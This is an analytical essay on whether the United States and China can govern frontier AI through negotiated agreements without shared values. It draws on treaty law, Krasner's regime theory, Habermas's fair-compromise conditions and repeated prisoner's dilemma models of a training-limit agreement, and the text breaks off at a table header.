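# Can international AI governance rest on negotiated agreements between states that do not share values?

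## What the question asks and the terms it uses

International AI governance is the agreements, rules and institutions through which states try to manage artificial intelligence (AI) across borders. Companies, researchers and campaign groups take part in much of it, but Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that states still set the agenda, negotiate the texts and decide how to carry them out. The commitments states make are largely soft law, which has no legal force.

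The two most important of these states are the United States, a constitutional democracy, and China, where the Communist Party governs alone. Each government rejects much of the other's political order, but they still talk about AI risks. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, while President Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". He and President Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, days after Washington had moved to further restrict China's access to the technology. They promised greater cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

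The question is whether states that do not share values can govern AI through agreements they negotiate, or whether rules last only where the parties share values, answer to a stronger authority, or both. An agreement governs AI if states and their companies act differently because of it, and continue to do so after the circumstances that produced it have changed.

### Sovereignty, treaties and regimes

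The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* defines sovereignty as supreme authority within a territory. Authority here means a right to command, which is more than the power to coerce. Sovereignty also means that outsiders may not interfere in how a state governs and that no higher authority stands over it. Scholars of international relations call this absence of authority above states anarchy, though a world in that condition can be quite orderly. Sovereignty does not have to cover everything. Many members of the European Union, for example, decide their own defence but share decisions on trade and currency with the Union.

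States can bind themselves by treaty even though there is no authority above them. Under Article 2 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty is a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever the document is called. Article 26 obliges the parties to perform it in good faith, and Article 27 bars them from using their domestic law as an excuse for not doing so. These duties rest on consent, so a state that dislikes one provision can often sign with a reservation that excludes it, provided the treaty allows this and the reservation does not defeat the treaty's purpose. The preamble describes treaties as a means of cooperation among nations "whatever their constitutional and social systems", so the law of treaties does not require common values. This does not settle whether treaties between very different states work,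 because a state can have a legal duty that nobody is able to enforce.

Much of AI diplomacy produces texts that are not treaties. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that works on codifying international law, is now trying to define such texts. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, presented the provisional wording of the commission's drafting committee, which describes a written agreement between states or international organisations that does not as such create rights, obligations or other binding effects under international law. To avoid treaty vocabulary, the committee refers to "participants" in such an agreement rather than "parties". Fife notes that the agreement can still be binding under a participant's internal law, and some members pointed out that it can count as evidence of how states understand an existing treaty.

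A regime is broader than either kind of text. Krasner (1982), in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, defines regimes as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which states' expectations converge in a given area. Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and what is right. Norms are standards of behaviour in the form of rights and obligations, rules are specific instructions about what to do or not do, and procedures are the usual ways of making and carrying out joint decisions. A regime survives changes to its rules or procedures, but a change to its principles or norms turns it into a different regime or ends it.

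Krasner illustrates this with the protection of foreign envoys. Governments weaken the regime when they bug embassies and send spies under diplomatic cover, but they do so in secret, which suggests that they accept the norm they are breaking. When groups with the Iranian government's approval seized American diplomats, they attacked the norm itself. Krasner adds in a footnote that Iran's behaviour may have come from an Islamic view of international relations that rejects a regime of European origin. If so, a difference in values led Iran to challenge a rule that nearly all governments, of whatever kind, find useful.

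Regimes also differ from agreements, which are often one-off. A regime's purpose is to make agreements easier. Krasner, following the political scientist Robert Jervis, does not count the restraints of the Korean War, such as not bombing sanctuaries, as a regime, because each side kept to them only out of short-term calculation. A regime needs "some sense of general obligation". His example is reciprocity, where a state gives up something now because it expects others to do the same later, though nobody has promised to. By this definition, a regime requires a little more than immediate self-interest. It's debatable whether reciprocity is a value or just long-term self-interest.

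### One ban and two reasons for it

Suppose that two states pass identically worded laws against using AI to pose as thousands of ordinary citizens online. The first, a liberal state, wants to protect voters' right to know whether the people arguing with them are real. The second is a party state, which worries that fake citizens could stir up a movement the party does not control.

The two states could turn their laws into an agreement by bargaining or by arguing. Bargaining means exchanging offers, promises and threats while each side keeps its own reasons. For example, the liberal state might offer to lift a tariff if the party state signs, or threaten to stop selling it chips if it does not. Arguing means giving reasons that both sides could accept as valid. A delegate might point out that no government, elected or not, can find out what its people think if a machine can pose as a million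 of them. Real talks probably mix the two. Delegations can argue about how well detection works and then bargain over who pays for it.

The result can be a consensus, in which both states accept the agreement for the same reasons, or a compromise, in which each accepts it for its own. On the day of signing, nobody can tell from the text which it is. The difference appears in cases the text does not settle. Suppose the party state's propaganda office starts running forged citizens who praise the party. The liberal state sees a plain breach of the ban, because the practice violates rights whoever is behind it, but the party state never meant the ban to apply to the party. Treaty law does not obviously resolve the dispute. Under Article 31 of the United Nations convention, the words take their ordinary meaning in light of the treaty's object and purpose, and the two states never agreed on the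 purpose. A compromise therefore needs more exact drafting than a consensus, because the negotiators have to find the cases where the two states' reasons lead to different answers and settle those cases in the text.

The two states can have two kinds of things in common before they negotiate. Thick shared values are agreement on substantive ideals such as human rights, democracy or a conception of the good society, and these two states have little of that. Thin common ground is the minimum that parties can share without common ideals: survival, reciprocity, keeping agreements, a common description of a risk. The two states have quite a lot of this, since both believe that machines can create fake citizens in bulk and each wants to avoid the other's fakes. The preamble to the United Nations convention includes both kinds. It lists good faith and the keeping of agreements alongside universal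 respect for human rights, and its signatories include governments that mean very different things by human rights.

There is some evidence of thin common ground on AI between China and the United States. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Xiao Qian reports that many experts on both sides have similar concerns about where AI is heading, whatever their politics. Sun Chenghao suggests that the two countries could come to see each other as "co-risk bearers". Even this limited common ground takes work to establish. Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks since 2019, and much of the output is reports on what the terms mean. People who choose to spend years in such talks are likely to be more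 alike than their governments are, so this is modest evidence about states.

The two states in the example could use argument to agree on what the danger is, bargain over the terms, and sign a compromise without agreeing about rights. Blurring these distinctions makes it easy to miss that states without common ideals can do more than threaten each other.

### Why a few states matter most

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a system stops counting as frontier AI as better ones appear. Building a frontier system takes an enormous number of specialised chips running in data centres, and these are in very few places.

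Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts chips by owner and puts China's share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, but it leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An older Epoch AI count, from May 2025, looked at clusters of AI chips and gave China 15% and the United States about three-quarters. China's share is uncertain, but none of these estimates brings it near the American share.

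The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. It also finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

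The contest among AI developers is between the United States and China, which account for nearly all the estimated computation behind the frontier models in an Epoch database, according to *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*. Revenue is less evenly spread. On Epoch AI's figures, China's six leading AI firms combined earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic combined earn from AI. Neither computation nor revenue directly measures what AI systems can do. Stanford HAI cites a small model that comes close to one nearly 90 times its size on several benchmarks because its training data was prepared more carefully, so a lead in chips probably overstates a lead in ability.

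This concentration means that few states need to agree on governance, but either of the two largest, the United States and China, can make an agreement fail by staying out. Sun writes in Xiao and colleagues that no effective framework can function without both. They are also the clearest cases of what can be called sanction-capable states, meaning states that can seriously penalize others for breaking an agreement, through trade, technology controls or force. The United States can withhold chips, and on 16 November 2026 it restricted remote access to some of them, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China can withhold rare earths, and did so in 2025 in response to American tariffs, according to CBS News. Taiwan matters because one company there, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, so a conflict over the island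 would disrupt everyone's supply.

### A ladder of possible agreements

Agreements on AI can ask for very little or a great deal. The depth of an agreement is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Five kinds of agreement, from shallow to deep, look like this when the two states from the example adopt them:

| Rung | What the states undertake | With the forged citizens | What each gives up |
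|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Incident channel | To warn and answer each other when an AI system causes trouble across the border | One side calls to ask whether a wave of fake accounts is an attack, a crime or a malfunction | Some secrecy about failures |
| 2. Exchange of testing methods | To explain how they test AI systems for dangerous abilities | Experts compare ways of detecting the fakes | Some know-how |
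| 3. Common tests | To run the same tests before release and accept the results | Every new model has to refuse to impersonate citizens in bulk | Sole control over release standards |
| 4. Prohibited uses | To refrain from named uses of AI | The ban itself | A tool the state might want |
| 5. Limits on training | To cap the computation that goes into producing new frontier models | Neither side builds a model above an agreed size | A chance to pull ahead |

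The order of the rungs is approximate. A ban on something neither side wants to do requires almost no sacrifice and may be shallower than a common test. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should always control nuclear weapons. That agreement belongs on rung 4, but Sun, in Xiao and colleagues, thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, which suggests that the promise still permits many uses of AI in those systems. After the Shenzhen meeting, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described a broader understanding that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The depth of that understanding depends on whether it rules out any weapon that either army was planning to build.

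An agreement's depth is separate from its legal form. A treaty to keep a telephone line open is binding but shallow, while a non-binding joint statement on capping training runs would be deep if states kept to it. The need for shared values also doesn't rise steadily with each rung. The argument about the propaganda office comes up on rung 4, where the two states have to define misuse. A training cap, on rung 5, is measured in chips and computation, which governments with opposite ideals can count the same way. The more likely obstacles there are that the two states can't see each other's data centres, or that one of them is ahead and intends to stay ahead.

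### Four answers

- The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas holds that powerful states can settle global policy by negotiating fair compromises, without a world government above them.
- The interest-based theory of regimes, which Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, helped to found, holds that states will build and keep common rules where each would do worse acting alone.
- The sceptical argument from power, which Susan Strange made in the same volume as Krasner's essay, holds that such arrangements give way as soon as bargaining power or national interests shift.
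- The argument from shared values holds that without common ideals an agreement is only a modus vivendi, a settlement that the parties keep while the balance of power and interest behind it lasts.

The points on which they part are these:

- Interests: whether a common danger gives a state enough reason to hold back when holding back may cost it the lead.
- Power shifts: whether an agreement can outlive a change in who is stronger.
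- Verification, the means by which parties check whether the others comply: whether it can reach into laboratories and data centres that each side would rather keep closed.
- Enforcement, the costs imposed on a party found in breach: whether rival states can supply these themselves, or can make the agreement self-enforcing, so that every party prefers to keep it given how the others would respond to a breach.
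- Legitimacy: whether governments and their citizens will go on accepting rules that they regard as a deal with a rival and not as right in themselves.

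## Habermas on bargaining between states without a world government

Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) spent most of his career studying how people can settle conflicts by giving each other reasons. In his later work he asked whether states can do the same, and his answer leaves much to bargaining. He did not want a world state. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he did not advocate global democracy in any strong sense either, because he thought a people can govern itself only where citizens feel some solidarity, which comes from a common history and institutions.

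The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* traces how he came to accept bargaining. In a 1962 book, he complained that public debate in modern democracies had turned into negotiation between interest groups, which bypassed public reasoning. By *Legitimation Crisis* (1973), he accepted compromise as a fallback when people could not find a shared interest through argument. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), his main work on law and democracy, he treated fair compromise as a regular part of lawmaking.

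### When a compromise is fair

*Between Facts and Norms* starts from Habermas's discourse principle, under which a rule is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a rational discussion. Many political disputes can't meet this test directly, sometimes because no arrangement is equally good for all sides and they share no values by which to rank their claims. Habermas thinks the sides may then bargain, and that the result can be legitimate even though each accepts it for its own reasons. The United States and China are in roughly this position when they talk about AI.

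He sets three conditions for an acceptable compromise:

- Every party does better under the compromise than with no agreement at all.
- Nobody can withdraw from the cooperation and still enjoy its benefits, which rules out free riders.
- No party puts more into the cooperation than it gets out of it, which rules out exploitation.

A deal can meet either the first or the third condition without meeting the other, although the two look alike. The first requires that *b* − *c* > *d*, and the third that *b* ≥ *c*, where *b* is what a party gains from the cooperation, *c* is what it contributes, and *d* is how it fares if the talks fail.

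Suppose the ban on forged citizens that the two states were considering is worth 3 to the party state, but signing means giving up a propaganda tool worth 8. If the party state's payoff without a deal (*d*) is 0, it won't sign, because signing would leave it at −5. Now suppose the liberal state threatens to stop selling it chips unless it signs, which would be a loss of 10. Signing becomes the better choice, because −5 is better than −10. The deal now meets the first condition, that both sides prefer it to no deal, yet the party state still gives up 8 and gets 3. Threats work by lowering *d*, so almost any successful blackmail would be acceptable under a theory that required only the first condition.

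Habermas accepts threats as part of bargaining, but he asks that the parties have equal opportunities to put pressure on each other, so that every affected interest has a fair chance of prevailing. He asks for this because the terms of a compromise partly reflect the parties' strength, and no common reason shows the terms to be right. If a compromise is to be more than a record of who was stronger, its fairness has to come from the procedure. But the parties can't settle the procedure by bargaining too, because the stronger side would then write the rules. They have to justify the procedure with reasons that all of them could accept, so argument governs bargaining indirectly, through its rules.

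Inside a state, it is fairly clear how this could work. A union and an employer bargain over wages, while a parliament debates whether workers may strike and whether employers may lock them out. No parliament sits above the United States and China, so their negotiators would have to agree among themselves on what counts as fair bargaining. A common idea of fairness is already a small shared value. It belongs to the thin common ground, close to reciprocity, but it requires more than overlapping interests.

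Critics have doubted the link between argument and power even within states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist William Scheuerman objects that Habermas never specifies where in the institutions, or how, public argument becomes administrative power. This gap is wider between states. The American political scientist William Riker and his school went further, arguing that the equal interest of all is an illusion. If they are right, politics can produce only compromises, and Habermas loses his basis for telling fair ones from unfair ones.

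### Three levels and no world state

Habermas developed his international model in *The Divided West* (2004) and in the essay *A Political Constitution for the Pluralist World Society?*, which exists in a published version (2005) and a much longer draft. He wrote both versions soon after the American invasion of Iraq, when the United Nations was discussing its own reform.

The essay begins with Immanuel Kant, who hoped in the 1790s for a legal order in which individuals everywhere would have rights as citizens of the world. Kant could picture this only as a world republic, but he feared that such a republic would become a "soulless despotism", so he proposed a loose league of nations instead. Habermas thinks that Kant saw only these two options because he assumed that a constitution always creates a state.

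There is an older tradition in which a constitution restrains powers that already exist. Habermas points to the assemblies of early modern Europe, in which nobles, clergy and towns set limits on the monarch and on each other. A constitution of that kind can bind the powerful without democratic origins, and nobody has to build a new state first. Habermas wants to extend it to the world, with states as the existing powers. The result has three levels:

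| Level | Who acts there | What they deal with | Where legitimacy comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supranational | A reformed United Nations and a stronger International Criminal Court | Peace and human rights only | Basic moral duties, and the legitimacy of the member states |
| Transnational | Great powers and regional blocs such as the European Union | Energy, finance, trade, the environment | Fair negotiation, and whatever legitimacy the participants have at home |
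| National | States | Their own laws, and force on behalf of the higher levels | Democratic procedure |

Habermas deliberately keeps the top level narrow. Unlike a state, the world organisation could not extend its own powers. It would have to act against every violation of peace or human rights, not just those its leading members care about.

Most of what governments argue about would be handled at the middle level. Habermas imagines a small number of "global players" there, each with a mandate to negotiate and enough power to carry out the results across a large territory. They would form changing coalitions, check one another and negotiate binding compromises. International politics would continue much as we know it, except that war would no longer be a legitimate means.

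That exception matters for the fairness of the bargaining because the world organisation removes one way of making *d* worse for the other side. A state could still threaten to withhold chips or rare earths, but it could not threaten to invade. Habermas's top level therefore affects bargaining at the middle level, even though it makes no economic policy. If it fails to prevent war, compromises at the middle level are also less likely to be fair.

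### Law above, force below

A world organisation without an army still needs its decisions carried out. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, thought that people obey the law in exchange for protection, so whoever makes the law must also control the force that backs it. Habermas sides with Kant, who held that the validity of law rests partly on the threat of sanctions and partly on reasons for recognising it. If law rests partly on such reasons, one body can make it while others keep control of the force that backs it.

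Habermas sees this split in two existing institutions. Members of the United Nations keep their armies but leave decisions about the use of force to the Security Council, except in urgent self-defence. If the Council decides to intervene, only some members need to lend it the means. The European Union is his better example. Its laws override those of member states far more powerful than the institutions in Brussels, and these states apply EU law with their own officials and police.

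The European Union shows that law can bind states that keep all the means of force. However, its members are democracies with independent courts, and they would lose a great deal by leaving. The case is evidence that separating law from force works among states that already share a lot, and much weaker evidence that it would work among rivals. Habermas writes in the draft that the premise is not yet established at the level of the United Nations.

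The record of the United Nations is weaker. The draft relies heavily on a December 2004 report by a panel that Secretary-General Kofi Annan had appointed. The panel contrasted the swift response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 with the response to the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, which killed as many people as three such attacks every day for 100 days. Habermas treats this disparity as a mistake the organisation can learn from. It could equally be the expected result of depending on member states for force, since they provide it where their own interests are at stake.

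Enforcement is hardest against the states that matter most for AI. Habermas acknowledges that the great powers can veto any Security Council resolution directed against them. Member states can therefore use force to hold a weak state to the law, but the United States and China would have to obey it for other reasons.

### How much the parties have to share

Habermas's model relies on some shared values, though its middle level might appeal to people who want to govern AI without them, because the parties bargaining there can each keep their own reasons. Human rights are one of the world organisation's two purposes, and its decisions can count as legitimate only if people around the world accept those purposes.

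Habermas thinks the duties not to commit crimes against humanity and not to wage wars of aggression are "rooted in all cultures". When a government breaks them, people who have little else in common share the outrage. The claim is plausible for these two duties, which only prohibit certain acts. Scheuerman doubts that the consensus on human rights is strong enough to legitimate the top level of Habermas's system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the rights of gay and transgender people as a contentious case.

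Some of that doubt comes from an ambiguity in the longer draft, where Habermas describes a background consensus that would include all the human rights the General Assembly has adopted. These include political rights, such as the right to take part in government, which a liberal state and a party state interpret very differently. States probably do agree on the two prohibitions, at least in the sense that almost no government openly defends breaking them, but their agreement on the full list of rights seems to be mainly formal.

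Habermas calls the moral minimum "overly slender" for settling distributive questions. Within a state, redistributive policies need approval through elections and a parliament, but no such channel exists between states. He therefore wants the global players to bring democratic legitimacy from home.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places illiberal and undemocratic powers on Habermas's middle level alongside democratic ones, so he clearly expects bargaining to include states like China. A one-party state can negotiate and carry out a compromise as well as a democracy can, but it can't supply democratic consent. If that consent were required, no agreement between Washington and Beijing would qualify, whatever its terms. In his later writings, Habermas made fair negotiation the standard for this level, which allows China to be a full partner but gives American voters a weaker guarantee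 than the theory first seemed to offer.

Unequal power makes even that standard hard to meet. Habermas raises this point against Anne-Marie Slaughter, an American scholar of international law who had suggested that networks of officials could govern if they took account of the interests of all peoples. He asks who would decide what those interests are when bargaining power in the networks is as unequal as military and economic power. The same question applies to the global players in his own proposal. He can answer that a few large players would be more equal to each other than the nearly two hundred states are now. That is true, but it doesn't help the states that belong to no bloc.

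In *Tasks of a Global Civil Society* (2005), the political theorist Adam Lupel raises a different weakness. Lupel notes that Habermas wants world law to have coercive power over governments but also thinks democratic legitimacy depends on civic solidarity. Habermas had written that even a worldwide consensus on human rights could not replace the solidarity that grew up within nation states. Lupel concludes that the path from nation states through regional unions to world law fails at the last step, because a political identity general enough for the whole world would be too weak to support democratic law.

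Habermas answers that different levels of governance need different amounts of legitimacy. A court that punishes crimes against humanity applies rules that people already accept, so it needs less solidarity than a parliament that raises taxes. This argument is persuasive as long as the world organisation keeps to clear cases, but less so as its task grows. Habermas nevertheless approves of the panel's proposal to expand the meaning of security to cover poverty, disease and environmental damage.

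The philosopher Cristina Lafont criticises Habermas's division of labour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that sending all social and economic questions to the middle level leaves nobody able to deal with human rights violations caused by global inequality. The world organisation would be concerned with people killed by a government but not with people who die because of an unfair trade deal, even though the harm to them is just as great.

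Habermas returned to the legitimacy problem in a 2008 article in the journal *Constellations*. He proposed that individuals and states both count as founders of the world constitution, and that a reformed General Assembly contain representatives of both. The assembly would interpret and develop the United Nations Charter, but would not make policy as a national parliament does. Citizens would have to learn to consider questions both as members of a nation with interests and as members of a world community with standards of justice.

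This partly answers Lupel, because it gives world law a source other than bargains between governments. Members of an assembly could also raise Lafont's objection by debating whether extreme poverty violates the Charter. But the assembly could not redistribute anything, so the remedy would still depend on the powers whose bargains had caused the harm. The proposal also requires more common ground with a state like China than the original model did, because having representatives speak for citizens and not for governments is a liberal democratic idea.

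Some philosophers, including John Rawls, have had the more basic worry that Habermas's political theory depends on his disputed philosophy of language. This matters less for agreements on AI, because two governments can follow Habermas's rules for fair bargaining without having any view about how language works.

### The missing players and the states that learn

Even if Habermas's design is sound, the world may lack the global players it requires. He said that most of them did not exist. In the published essay, he counted only the United States, though at one point in the longer draft he added China and "perhaps" Russia. He hoped that other countries would follow the European Union's example and form regional powers, but he called the existing associations in Asia, Africa and the Americas weak beginnings.

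This gap is less serious for AI than for the problems he had in mind. A climate agreement has to include many polluters. Frontier AI depends on chips that are mostly in one country, and the two states best placed to negotiate over it are the two he accepts with the least hesitation in his draft. But he wanted changing coalitions, which need at least three players. With only two, no one can join the weaker side when the stronger one overreaches. The European Union might have been the third player, and its market still gives it some influence, but it has little of the computing power.

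The model also requires states to change how they see themselves. In Habermas's account, political leaders first agree to rules that their governments and citizens do not yet believe in. At first everyone supports the rules only in words. Then people start to quote them in public debate, officials get used to working under them, and governments discover that cooperation benefits them. Eventually a state thinks of itself as a member of an organisation and not only as an independent power. Habermas admits that without this hypothesis he could hardly give plausible empirical grounds for his project.

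European integration fits the description well, but the war in Iraq is harder to interpret. Habermas considers it a sign of the United Nations' importance that the United States felt forced into a confrontation with it over approval for the invasion. Lupel recalls that as many as 30 million people demonstrated against the war on 15 February 2003, and that the United States went ahead anyway. The American government evidently cared about approval, but less than the theory requires, because it did not accept the refusal. Habermas concedes in the draft that a superpower finds it hardest to start seeing itself as one player among others, which means that the states whose restraint would matter most are the slowest to learn.

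This part of the theory also appeals to values in another way. Habermas expects religious and nationalist agitation to become less likely as a liberal civic culture takes hold within countries. A party state doesn't have such a culture, and a liberal state can lose its own. If the learning process depends on liberal citizens at home, states without common values could sign fair compromises and still fail to develop the attitude that is supposed to make those compromises last. But Habermas also allows that states can learn from experience that cooperation benefits them, and any government can learn this way. This is very close to what interest-based theories of regimes say.

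### Technical and political questions, and where AI would fall

Habermas divides cross-border problems into technical and political questions. States can handle technical questions through existing networks of officials, by exchanging information, consulting, training each other's staff and agreeing on controls. His examples are common measurements, telecommunications, disaster prevention, epidemics and organised crime. Political questions, such as energy, finance and the environment, affect how wealth and burdens are distributed, and so involve interests deeply rooted in the structure of each society. These questions require the global players to negotiate compromises.

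The line between technical and political questions is blurrier than the lists suggest. Habermas grants that technical questions also involve conflicting interests and that the details can be "fatally complex". A subject can also move from one list to the other. Reporting cases of a new disease is a technical matter, but deciding who gets the first million doses of a vaccine is a distributive one. How political a question is depends on how much the parties stand to lose from the answer, which can change during the talks.

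Habermas's model predates frontier AI, and the essay doesn't discuss the technology. What follows applies his categories to it.

The shallowest agreements are technical. A channel for AI incidents resembles disaster prevention, and an exchange of testing methods resembles the harmonisation of measurements. If Habermas is right, officials can set these up without sharing values or settling what is fair. Common tests before release also begin as a technical matter, but they become political once a failed test keeps a company's main product off the market, because whoever designs the test then helps decide who earns money from AI.

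Some AI dangers look like questions of security, which would move them to the top level. The 2004 panel, which Habermas quotes with approval, counted any event that leads to large-scale death and undermines states as a threat to international security. It used the influenza pandemic after the First World War as an example, so the threat need not be military. An AI system that helped somebody start a pandemic would clearly fit. But in another passage of the draft, Habermas assigns the containment of "collective risks" to transnational negotiation, and he says that law and military force cannot solve such problems.

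The two passages are compatible if one separates wrongs from risks. A government that used AI to attack another country's population would violate a duty that the world organisation exists to enforce. A laboratory that trains a powerful model with inadequate safeguards imposes a risk on others in the course of ordinary business, as a polluting factory does, and states would have to negotiate how much of this risk to tolerate. Assigning both cases to the world organisation would change little in practice, since the United States and China could each veto any measure against itself.

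The ban on forged citizens concerns the purpose of political debate, and the two states disagree about that in principle. It fits badly anywhere in Habermas's model because it isn't about peace and has little to do with money. Habermas expects conflicts between cultures to strain transnational negotiation most, so the ban would probably be negotiated at that level. His model gives the negotiators a fair procedure but no common purpose to appeal to when the propaganda office starts forging supporters.

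A limit on training is the clearest distributive case, and all three conditions for a fair compromise apply to it. First, each side must prefer the limit to an unrestricted race, which a state that expects to win the race may not. Second, the agreement must prevent free riding, whether by states outside it that go on training large models or by companies that move to those states. The third condition, that neither side is exploited, is the hardest to judge. A freeze on each country's total computing power would make the large American lead permanent, and China could reasonably say that it was giving up more than it received. An equal ceiling on the size of each model would mainly bind the side able to build larger ones, and the United States could make the same complaint. Habermas's conditions exclude the most lopsided of these deals, but the two governments would have to choose among the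 rest by bargaining, and the United States would have the stronger position because it has most of the chips.

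## The case that common interests are enough

Institutionalists, who developed the interest-based theory of regimes, expect much less of states than Habermas did. They think governments can keep common rules even when they are selfish and suspicious and reject everything the other side believes.

### Reciprocity between enemies

The political scientist Robert Axelrod made the basic argument in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He studied the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Selfish players who meet only once will both defect. Axelrod invited experts to submit computer programs that would play the game against each other many times. The winner, tit for tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other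 player's last move. It won again in a second, larger tournament, even though the new entrants knew it had won the first.

Axelrod's best-known historical case is the trenches of the First World War. On quiet stretches of the front, British and German units left each other alone for long periods and retaliated when the other side broke the truce. They were enemies, but the same units faced each other day after day, so each had the chance to punish the other's attacks. The truces collapsed when headquarters ordered raids, because the men could not fake raids as they had faked shelling.

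Robert Keohane applied this reasoning to governments in *After Hegemony* (1984). The United States had sponsored the post-war rules on trade, money and oil, and many scholars expected the rules to decay as American dominance declined. Keohane thought they could survive. He adopted the sceptics' assumption that states are rational egoists, and asked why such states would want regimes.

Part of his answer is that regimes reduce transaction costs, meaning the trouble and expense of making and keeping a deal. Without a regime, governments have to find the right officials, agree on terms and work out how to handle breaches for every new question. A regime lets them settle much of this once. For example, if Washington and Beijing already run an incident channel, they can use it when an incident happens instead of having to set one up.

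Governments also turn down deals they would like because they can't tell whether the other side will deliver, much as a buyer may refuse a good used car for fear that it is bad. Regular meetings and reports supply some of the missing information. They also create a record that a government may want to protect, since other states will be slower to sign agreements with one that has cheated. Reputation restrains a government less if it thinks one breach will put it permanently ahead, because it then expects to need fewer agreements.

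The argument does not assume shared values, and the legal scholar Matthias Kettemann applies it to AI. In *Global AI governance essential in a divided world* (2026), he points out that past rules on arms, trade and the environment grew out of intense competition and succeeded because states recognised that uncoordinated action would leave everyone worse off. He thinks this leaves room for different values and political systems. Whether AI is a similar case depends on what each state gains by cheating and how long it expects to keep dealing with the other.

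### How patient the two states have to be

Suppose that the liberal state and the party state from the earlier example agree to limit the training of new models, and that each decides every year whether to keep to the limit. The usual payoffs for a prisoner's dilemma are:

- *T* = 5 for a state that races while the other holds back
- *R* = 3 for each state if both hold back
- *P* = 1 for each state if both race
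- *S* = 0 for a state that holds back while the other races.

A government usually cares less about next year's payoff than about this year's. The discount factor, *δ*, measures how much less. At 0.9, a payoff of 10 next year is worth 9 today. Assume also that if either state breaks the limit, both race for ever after. Keeping the limit is then worth *R* every year, which adds up to *R*/(1 − *δ*). Breaking it is worth *T* once and *P* in every later year, or *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*). A state does at least as well by keeping the limit if

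*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

This is not very demanding. But if racing alone could bring a decisive lead, *T* might be 20 instead of 5, and the threshold would rise to 17/19, or about 0.89. (With a *T* of 20 the two states would do even better by taking turns to cheat, but nobody can take turns at a decisive lead.)

The discount factor must also account for the chance that the game ends. A government that values next year at 95% of this year, and sees a 10% chance that somebody wins the race before then, has an effective discount factor of about 0.86. It would keep the limit if cheating yielded 5 and break it if cheating yielded 20. Slow detection raises the threshold because the cheater receives *T* for longer.

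*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, treats the end of the race as a central problem. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. The study models the race as a series of rounds. If both sides know which round is the last, neither has anything to lose by cheating in it, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and cooperation unravels. An unknown end date avoids this, and in RAND's model AGI may arrive in any round. Cooperation is easier in the model when AGI probably won't arrive soon and cautious development brings large benefits in the meantime. States would therefore find it easiest to agree on restraint while AGI still seems far away, which may also be when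 they feel the least need for restraint.

The threat to race for ever is also not very believable, because after a breach both states would gain by resuming cooperation. Tit for tat is milder, but one accidental breach can set off endless retaliation. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) discusses a better rule, which game theorists call Getting Even. A state that cheated for one year has to hold back for a year while the other races. The injured state benefits from that year, so it has no reason to waive the penalty. With the original payoffs, the rule requires a discount factor of about 0.67 instead of 0.5. If *T* is 20, one year of holding back is too small a penalty to deter any state.

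The repeated game shows that selfish states can keep an agreement, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. Even very patient states may fail to cooperate, because if each expects the other to race every year, neither gains by holding back alone.

### Which game AI safety resembles

Some problems that states share are easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can leave to catch a hare alone. Each would rather stay if the other stays, so the only obstacle is doubt about whether the other will. Pure coordination problems are easier still. Two states that want a common format for incident reports mainly need to choose the same one, and neither gains by secretly using another.

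All three games occur in AI safety. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests how AI models act in such games, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, adopting safe practices as a stag hunt and setting standards as coordination. Of the agreements on the ladder, an incident channel is therefore close to coordination, and common tests are close to a stag hunt.

Limits on training are harder to classify. If a state lost control of an advanced system, the damage would reach its rival too. We can include this risk in the payoffs above by subtracting an expected harm, *h*, from both states' payoffs whenever at least one of them races. Racing alone then yields 5 − *h*, while mutual restraint still yields 3, so once *h* is more than 2, a state no longer gains by cheating on a partner who holds back.

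| Expected harm to each state if anyone races | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | How sure a state must be that the other will hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
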